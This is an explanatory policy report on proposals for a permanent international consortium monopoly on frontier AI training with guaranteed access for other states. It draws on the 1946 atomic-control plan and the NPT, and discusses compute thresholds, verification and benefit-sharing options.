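# A Permanent Monopoly on Building Frontier AI, with Access Guaranteed to All States

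## The bargain and its nuclear model

A permanent monopoly on frontier AI with guaranteed access is a proposed international agreement under which only a consortium of governments may build frontier AI, but every state may use it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. States that give up building it in return for access are called recipient states, and the consortium's binding promise to keep supplying them is called the access guarantee.

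In its simplest form, the bargain consists of two promises with no end date. The recipient state promises that neither its government nor anyone on its territory will build frontier AI. The consortium promises to keep supplying that state with access to its models, computing power, a share of its profits, or some mixture of these. The consortium can stop supplying within a day, but a state that stopped building would lose its engineers and let its data centres age, and it would need years to recover them. This difference causes much of the difficulty in drafting such an agreement.

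Nobody has tried this bargain with AI. Governments considered it for nuclear energy in 1946, but in 1968 they settled on a treaty with very different terms. An argument from the nuclear case therefore depends on whether the AI bargain resembles the 1946 proposal or the 1968 treaty.

### What the consortium would keep and what it would supply

Training builds an AI model. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without permission. A supplier that wants to stay in control therefore keeps the weights and offers hosted access, which it can cut off. Users send requests over a network, and the supplier's machines do the inference.

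Both operations need compute, meaning chips and processing time on them, but frontier training needs it on an industrial scale. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more, and thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Such a run would take tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people uses.

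An installation of that size is hard to hide, so a treaty could plausibly forbid frontier training and leave inference alone. Belfield compares chips to uranium and training to enrichment, which raises the share of fissile uranium to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for weapons. By Belfield's account, the chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one, because each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The comparison holds only while frontier models need so much compute. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways of spreading one training run over many sites, would weaken it.

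### Two proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the monopoly in its plainest form in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, but most definitions describe a system that can do most of the valuable work people do.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such development everywhere else. If a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, auditing the finished model is too late, so somebody has to monitor the training and be able to stop it. Hausenloy and colleagues concluded that this requires a single central facility.

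Signatory states would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above a set amount of compute. They would also withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal everywhere. Inside the facility, researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and only then slowly build more capable ones. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait. Recipient states could therefore go years without a new general-purpose model while the consortium kept its monopoly.

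The benefits are the least developed part of the plan. Hausenloy and colleagues expected scientific results to come first, in fields such as medicine, because the facility could begin with narrow systems built for specific scientific tasks. Sharing such results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later and be distributed equitably among members, but Hausenloy and colleagues did not specify how. They imagined member states deploying the systems but gave no state a right to one. They expected governments to join for economic gain and greater safety, even without access to the consortium's research.

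Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes nearer to an access guarantee. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium of the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Other governments and companies could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to all states "in good standing", half divided equally among them and half by population.

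A state outside the project has good standing if it has verifiably not trained models above the project's limit without permission and has not attacked a member, by cyberattack or otherwise. It may buy hosted access to the models that the project chooses to make available, trade in AI products and collect part of the profits. It also receives commitments that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty, and a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable. A state that loses its good standing loses all of these benefits, along with AI-related trade.

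For recipient states, the offer is conditional. The project picks which models to open, so a state could keep every promise and still lack access to the best model. The project also decides which states are in good standing by a two-thirds vote, which cannot pass without the United States. Forethought reserves influence over decisions and the ability to buy frontier chips for members.

Neither proposal is expressly permanent. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a moratorium that could last, with a compute limit that falls as algorithms improve. They gave no end date, but they did not say that the monopoly should never end. Forethought's draft treaty is explicitly interim, and its parties must make definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the same note, Forethought calls for "at least a short-term monopoly" and lists avoiding the lock-in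 of major decisions among its aims. Another published plan may be expressly permanent, but a government that signed a permanent monopoly would be going further than either of these proposals.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

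In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Producing nuclear power and producing a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and few able people would want such dreary work. Rivalry was a deeper problem, because if every state may run such plants, each suspects the others, and that suspicion gives it a motive to cheat.

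They proposed taking the dangerous steps out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would control, mine and enrich the world's uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on explosives. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, calls this a "world-wide monopoly" in most of the major areas of atomic energy. Under such a monopoly, as Barnard and colleagues put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal," so a mine or an enrichment plant in anyone else's hands is a violation.

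States and their companies would keep the safe activities: radioactive tracers for medicine, research reactors and, in time, power stations. They would depend on the Authority for fuel, which it would own and lease to them. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one more from the Authority's plants, because making the fuel also generated power. About half of all atomic power would therefore be an international monopoly.

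The power stations depended on Barnard and colleagues' belief that the Authority could "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would leave it good for a reactor but poor for a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so a state that wanted to undo the mixture would need a special plant. The idea caused enough public confusion that twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, clarified it in a press release, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that building a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that counting on even one year would be unwise without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. Denaturing helped but could not make the system safe by itself. An AI consortium would need a similar safeguard,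 a form of access that lets a state use a model but gives it little help in building one.

The consultants also planned for the arrangement's collapse by proposing to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, because the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. If one state seized those on its soil, others would have the same on theirs. The AI proposals give recipient states no such protection. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single facility, and Forethought places all of the project's compute on the territory of founding members.

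The consultants sought arrangements with "a reasonable prospect of validity for the next decade or two" and did not claim to settle the matter permanently. They expected the Authority to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous as knowledge advanced.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an amended version on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and the leased fuel, and remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. The main change was to enforcement. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, the consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch demanded swift and certain penalties, with no Security Council veto to protect a violator. Under his plan, the United States would stop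 making bombs and dispose of those it had only once an adequate system of control was working.

Within days, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed that order, banning and destroying the weapons before any system of control was in place. Neither government gave way, and the talks failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the American administration had itself lost hope in international control by mid-1946. Soviet papers in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable. They also had the alternative of building their own bomb, a project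 that had sped up after Hiroshima. According to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, the spy Klaus Fuchs had been passing them information from inside the American project.

The plan therefore failed before any state could test its central exchange by giving up enrichment to the Authority and leasing fuel from it instead. The episode is fair evidence that a state able to build for itself will be slow to join a monopoly, especially one in which the leading power disarms last. But we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a leased supply would satisfy a state that did join.

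A recipient state would also give up more under an AI bargain than states would have under the nuclear one in 1946, and what it gave up could keep growing. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the economic value of nuclear technology was unclear in the 1940s, whereas AI is already in use across the world economy. Extra nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious similar plateau for AI.

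### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and protects

In 1968, governments concluded the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which leaves the technology under national control, subject to inspection, an approach the consultants had rejected. The first four of its eleven articles, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), contain the core of the arrangement.

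- Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them.
- Article II binds all the other parties. They may not receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, make them, or seek help in making them.
- Article III requires those same states to accept safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. The sole purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons.
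- Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They hold it without discrimination, provided that they respect Articles I and II.

The treaty never uses the word "enrichment", which left governments room to argue over what it permits. Article II prohibits nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and enriched uranium is neither. Article III presupposes that states without weapons will have plants for making nuclear material, since it lets exporters sell them equipment for the "processing, use or production" of such material as long as safeguards apply. The treaty therefore does not itself ban enrichment, but it does not name enrichment as a right either. A supplier that declines to sell a particular plant can reply that Article IV obliges it only to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange.

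States have not abandoned the principle. Papers for the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, which Pandey (2026) quotes, still listed the inalienable right among its main goals, along with non-proliferation and the elimination of nuclear weapons.

A faithful copy of Article IV for AI would let every state train frontier models for peaceful purposes, under inspection, and would forbid only certain uses. The "NPT for AI" that Belfield outlines is close to this. States that meet the safeguards may import advanced chips in quantity and train with them, and states that don't are refused the chips. The permanent monopoly would instead forbid anyone outside it to train a frontier model for any purpose, whether running hospitals or guiding missiles.

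Article V is the part of the NPT most like the AI bargain. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. States that had renounced nuclear explosives could not do this themselves, so the treaty promised them the benefits without discrimination. The charge for the devices was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development. An international body on which these states were adequately represented was to handle the supply. A drafter could borrow a good deal from the rule on price and the guarantee of representation, but there is no record of how they work in practice, because no state ever received an explosion under Article V.

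### Which precedent fits

The AI bargain is stricter than Article IV. It more closely resembles the 1946 plan and later offers by suppliers to provide reactor fuel to states that would forgo enrichment. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same two precedents, citing the Atomic Development Authority and the IAEA's fuel bank as models for a body that would hold powerful AI and give many countries access to it. The paper suggests offering access to induce countries to accept limits on AI development. It also says that access alone would probably do little for societies without the infrastructure and training to use it, a problem that guaranteeing hosted access would not solve.

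| Arrangement | Who may take the dangerous step | What other states keep or receive | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plan | The Authority alone | Leased fuel, licensed reactors, research except on explosives | No fixed term; a design for "the next decade or two" |
| NPT | Any party, for peaceful purposes and under safeguards | The right to research, production and use | A decision on extension after 25 years; indefinite since 1995 |
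| MAGIC | The consortium alone | Narrow AI, and benefits on terms still to be settled | No end date |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, or others with its approval | Paid hosted access, trade, profits, commitments on sovereignty | Interim, to 2045 at the latest |
| Permanent bargain | The consortium alone | The access guarantee | No end |

The 1946 plan was less restrictive than a permanent AI monopoly in some respects. Barnard and colleagues wanted governments to be thoroughly informed about the Authority's work, and they warned against centralising anything that security did not require. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate compartments and face prison for disclosure, so a recipient state could lose the knowledge of how to build frontier AI as well as the right to do so. The NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.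 A drafter of the AI bargain must decide whether to allow the same, since the monopoly would not be permanent if a state could leave and build its own frontier AI.

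## Deciding what only the consortium may do

A treaty can separate building AI from using it by reserving for the consortium any computation that changes a model's weights. That covers training but leaves inference open to everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement that draws the same line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. The draft contains no monopoly, because it would stop frontier development everywhere until it could proceed safely, but its restrictions on ordinary states are close to those a recipient state would accept.

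On its own, the definition forbids too much, because a hospital that adjusts a model to read its own scans also changes the weights. Every proposal therefore permits training up to some amount of compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before a model exists. An inspector can, however, estimate the compute from the training plans.

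### The proposed lines

| | Free | Under supervision | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Smaller runs | A lower band, overseen by national governments | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | Up to 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^27, with the project's approval | Above 10^27 without approval |
| MIRI draft | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 | Above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of a finished model |

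The proposed compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is well over the limit in MAGIC and the MIRI draft. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, about thirty models were above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would therefore prohibit what many developers have already done. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

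Forethought's line of 10^27 FLOP is fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase takes about two and a half years. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, that site could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in under three weeks.

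Forethought's outline calls for a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but its treaty text would let a member exceed 10^27 FLOP under licence, if the project approves and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A true monopoly would require deleting the licence, but the check is worth keeping, because a model that does AI research could help its owner get around any limit on compute. The check's weak point is the word "meaningfully", because there is no agreed measure of it and existing models already give some help. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in spring 2025 and 8 per cent a year later.

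### Cases the line does not settle

Fine-tuning is a further round of training on new examples, and a ministry might use it to adapt a general model to its own language or law. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it could do so freely up to 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s. Above that, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The limits apply to each round separately, so a state could carry out many rounds just below 10^22 without reporting any of them. Tracking the total compute used to fine-tune each model would close this gap in principle. Small rounds can also improve a model more than their compute suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that a single improvement made after the main training usually helps as much as multiplying the training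 compute by 5 to 30.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks many times and adjusts its weights towards the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage of training with a smaller model. A rule based only on total FLOP would have treated GPT-5 as less of a concern than GPT-4.5. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, and a monopoly treaty would need to do the same, or a recipient state could use it to make a published model much more capable. It is hard to say how much 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would improve such a model, because companies publish too little about compute at this stage for Epoch AI to work out a trend. Reinforcement learning also alternates between running the model and updating it, which makes it harder to tell apart from permitted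 use.

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if it works longer on each problem, and a limit on training would not prevent this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for training. If the exchange also works in reverse, a state with plenty of chips could use more inference to make up for some of the training it had given up. Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with about a factor of 3 coming from better algorithms. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

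Scher and colleagues can leave inference alone because their draft freezes the models, but a consortium that keeps building models cannot. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, somebody has to monitor machines far too small to train it. The consortium could do most of that monitoring itself if it offered only hosted access. A state that wanted to run the consortium's models on its own chips would have to accept inspection of its inference as well.

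Narrow scientific models, which MAGIC would leave legal, are the most valuable thing a recipient state could keep building. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body approve exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP, if the work does not advance general abilities. Inspectors would then have to judge what a lawful project is really for, a problem the consultants of 1946 tried to avoid. Scher and colleagues expect some projects to be so hard to tell from forbidden research that auditors would have to be embedded in them. The exceptions are also discretionary, so a government negotiating for recipient states could ask for a presumption of approval, a deadline for each decision and written reasons for a refusal.

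No treaty can recall open-weight models, because their developers have published the weights for anyone to copy. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett calls verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people keep using these models but forbid large modifications through a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The same rule would suit a monopoly, along with a ban on publishing new frontier weights after a fixed date. Recipient states could then run the best open model from that date even if the consortium cut them off. That model would be better with each year of negotiation, which gives likely recipients a reason not to hurry.

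### What permanence does to a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, a rate that comes from work by Anson Ho and others on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Over ten years the effect on Forethought's line is

10^27 ÷ 3^10 = 10^27 ÷ 59,049 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

Sixteen chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would finish that run in about a month. At the start, reaching the same capability would have taken about 320,000 such chips three months.

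The threefold rate is probably too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Compute needed falls each year by | 10^27 FLOP after ten years | Time until 16 chips could do the run in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9.8 × 10^23 | 16 years |
| 3× | 1.7 × 10^22 | 10 years |
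| 10× | 10^17 | Just under 5 years |
| 50× | 10^10 | Just under 3 years |

The ten-year figures in the last two rows are hard to believe. Sixteen chips can perform 10^17 FLOP in sixteen seconds, and nobody expects to train a frontier model in that time. A tenfold yearly gain may describe the recent past and still be a poor guide to the next decade. Epoch AI notes in its own post that this rate would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar.

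The estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured falls of between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median near 10, and called the method quite unreliable. The figure in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from one way of weighting the data, but its author's overall guess was about 20. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools training and inference measurements and estimates a rate near the older one, with a low end of 1.9 times.

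The trend itself might not survive a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more as training runs grow. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured improvement would have been much smaller without growing compute. Developers held to small runs might therefore progress slowly, in which case a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the 2025 paper extrapolates to 10^23. Better data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a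 stronger one) also explain part of the gains, and they depend less on the size of a developer's own runs.

A cap on compute would also not stop people from finding new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had needed. About half would still have been possible on eight H100s. Discovery has taken little compute so far, even where the full benefit appeared only at scale. However, the estimates leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and the compute used to develop new methods has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so caps may restrict discovery more in future.

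Cheaper computing adds to the erosion. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued for ten years, half a million dollars, which bought 16 H100s in 2025, would buy about fifty times as much computing.

A drafter of a permanent treaty has to decide what the limit is meant to protect. If the aim is only to stop anyone from matching the consortium, a fixed limit might work for a long time, because the consortium's own models would keep improving while everyone else stayed below the limit. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of other hands, the limit has to fall whenever that capability takes less compute to reach. MAGIC's limit would fall this way, while Forethought leaves changes to the project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the practical choice as monitoring more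 and more compute over time or monitoring a great deal from the start.

As the threshold falls, it eventually applies in places that no arms treaty has covered. Scher and colleagues already require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, and MIRI's summary compares 16 H100s to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues add that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

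The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered machines, more efficient chips, and new ways to manufacture chips. States would have to prevent the prohibited part of this work, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues defend these limits as regrettable but necessary, and say they could end once certain conditions are met. Under a permanent monopoly the limits would never end, and they would come under greater pressure because the consortium would go on doing the forbidden research itself. Hausenloy and colleagues saw the risk in this and wanted the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states.

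A recipient state would therefore give up more each decade without signing anything new. In the first year, it forgoes a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which few states could afford. Ten years later, at the threefold rate, the same clause covers a university laboratory, and the research limits reach some of its lectures and papers. A government can judge what it gives up at first, but not what it will give up later, because that depends on a rate of progress that experts cannot estimate to within a factor of ten. The treaty should therefore state how far the threshold may fall before recipient states are entitled to more in return or to decide again.

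### What inspectors would have to watch

New chips are the easiest thing to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies make most of the memory used with them. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that production halt wherever they cannot. China's growing domestic industry is the main complication. A treaty lasting decades would also have to keep the supply chain this narrow by refusing chipmaking equipment to states that may want it for ordinary reasons.

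Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites public data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Intelligence agencies would do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. On the earlier assumptions, a capability that takes 320,000 chips three months to reach today would need only 100 chips for the same time after about seven years at the threefold rate, or three and a half at the tenfold rate. Sites able to reach that capability could therefore become too small to find reliably well within the first decade of a permanent treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* also concludes, in general terms, that finding hidden sites becomes intractable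 as the threshold falls.

Training spread across many small, individually legal sites would be even harder to detect. Barnett's *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for signs of such training in network traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

At a declared site, inspectors must establish that chips sold for inference are not being used for training. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster links between chips than inference did, so slow cables could limit a data centre to inference. Inspectors can also monitor power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against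 deliberate disguise. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reported a test in which a passive meter outside the chips caught most training hidden in declared inference within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute to achieve the same training result. This is encouraging for detecting long runs, which the meter can observe for many days. These findings apply to training in which the chips update the model in step, and to sites that inspectors already know about.

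*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, gives the fullest account of how such evidence could fit together. It describes six largely independent checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology and could begin soon, though how well they would work is unclear. A cheating state could probably get round the first three until they were much further developed. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to thousands of chips running for months. Their findings therefore support the idea that a treaty could be verified in its early years, but give little support for verifying one whose threshold has fallen to the size of a university cluster.

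Research is the least visible of the activities a treaty would cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a ban, aimed at covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, the use of known chips and the spread of knowledge. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of cost and benefit. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds matter most. Inspectors could manage those numbers, but nearer 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. As important research comes to need less compute, more of these people could do it. Interviews also work only if people do the research. *The Closing Window*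 notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. A recipient state would be renting such systems from the consortium.

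## Choosing what every state receives

The consortium could compensate states by renting them AI systems, but it could also publish its discoveries, pay out profits, hand over chips or even release its weights. These benefits differ in what a state can do with them and in how easily the consortium could take them back, so a government should decide which it wants before it bargains over amounts.

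### What there is to share, and why

The fullest catalogue of options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It divides the benefits by stage of production. A leading state or company can share the resources for developing AI (compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

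They also find three motives for sharing. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. Leading states have a geopolitical motive, since they can use benefits to win markets and allies, or to reward other countries for accepting safety rules.

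Each motive favours different benefits. In a summary of the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis say that shared resources suit the self-determination motive. They call money the most flexible benefit, but say it may not help a country take part in developing AI. A permanent monopoly fits the geopolitical motive best, because the consortium would be offering other states benefits in exchange for not building. It could also serve growth. But recipient states could adopt and regulate frontier AI without ever developing it, and only the right to build would restore that part of self-determination.

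The monopoly also changes what counts as a benefit. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish gains that spread passively through markets from those that somebody shares deliberately. Markets were already spreading gains in early 2025, when Dennis and colleagues observed that most of the world could download free models close to the frontier and that prices were falling. They thought deliberate sharing might be redundant, though further price cuts could depend on competition. Under a monopoly, no rival could undercut the consortium or publish a competing frontier model. The access guarantee would have to make up for the loss of free frontier models and competitive pricing before it left a recipient state better off.

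*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are sharing the money that AI earns, transferring technology and the skills to use it, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turns this into proposals for shared public datasets and models, credits for computing time, open-weight models, and patent pools and tiered licences like those that widened access to medicines. A permanent monopoly could fully keep the pillars on sharing money and containing dangerous capabilities. It would have to stop technology transfer short of the frontier, because the treaty would forbid a country to use the knowledge that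 would most help it build its own industry.

### Seven benefits compared

The table runs from the benefits that hand over least to those that hand over most.

| Benefit | What a state can do with it | What it still depends on | Can the consortium withdraw it? | Risk it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished discoveries and products | Make or buy a new drug, crop or material | The consortium's choice of problems; its own factories and clinics | Not after publication, but it can stop sharing new ones | Low, if somebody screens them |
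| Money or profit shares | Buy whatever it needs most | The consortium's profits and accounts | Future payments only | Low |
| Hosted access | Use a frontier model for permitted work | A network, and the consortium's machines and rules | Yes, within a day | Misuse, which the consortium can watch for |
| Models in data centres on its soil | The same work, with its data kept at home | Updates, spare parts and the operator's licence | Usually, by locking or erasing the weights | Theft of weights from many more sites |
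| Sealed weights on secured chips | Run a model that it cannot read or alter | Working chips, replacements and perhaps a renewed licence | Only if the licence expires | The same as open weights if the seal fails |
| Compute | Run models, and train them up to the limit | Chip suppliers, electricity and engineers | Cloud time at once; chips only by refusing replacements | Secret training |
| Open weights | Run, alter and copy a model without permission | Compute, and the next release | No | Anyone anywhere can remove the safeguards |

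The options further down the table generally give the state more freedom and the consortium less control. Any control the consortium keeps also lets it withdraw access. With hosted access, every request passes through the consortium's machines, so it can block a criminal user or correct a faulty model for everyone at once, but it can just as easily refuse a whole country. Once it has published a model's weights, it can do none of these things. Dennis and colleagues write that recalling widely distributed capabilities becomes "practically impossible".

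This trade-off matters much less for discoveries and money, because the consortium has little reason to control what a state does with a vaccine or a dollar. These benefits are the easiest to give irrevocably, but they are poor substitutes for a general-purpose technology.

### Discoveries and money

Narrow applications in health, farming and public services carry fewer security risks than general models, and Dennis and colleagues would start sharing them immediately. But recipient states would not choose the research, and a distant consortium may neglect their diseases, crops and languages, which local developers are more likely to work on. A treaty could reserve part of the consortium's research capacity for problems that recipient states choose. It should also settle who owns the results. Publishing a discovery does good but gives states no reason to comply, because even those that broke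 the treaty can use it. A patent preserves the incentive to comply because the consortium can withhold permission to use the discovery.

Money lets a state set its own priorities. It can also compensate for harm, which matters because a country may suffer from AI it does not use. T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, warned in a brief on compute that AI in one place can cause many job losses in another through global supply chains. Dennis and colleagues expect that automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work.

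Forethought's formula for the 10 per cent of equity reserved for states in good standing, half divided equally and half by population, shows how much depends on the method of division. Suppose that the project distributes $1 trillion of profit in a year, and that all 193 members of the United Nations qualify. Each half is then worth $50 billion. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a state receives

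$50 billion ÷ 193 + $50 billion × (its population ÷ 8.3 billion),

or about $259 million plus $6.02 for each inhabitant. The populations below are rounded to roughly their 2026 levels.

| State | Population | Total | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | $9.2 billion | $6.20 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | $1.7 billion | $7.10 |
| Uruguay | 3.4 million | $280 million | $82 |
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | $259 million | $27,000 |

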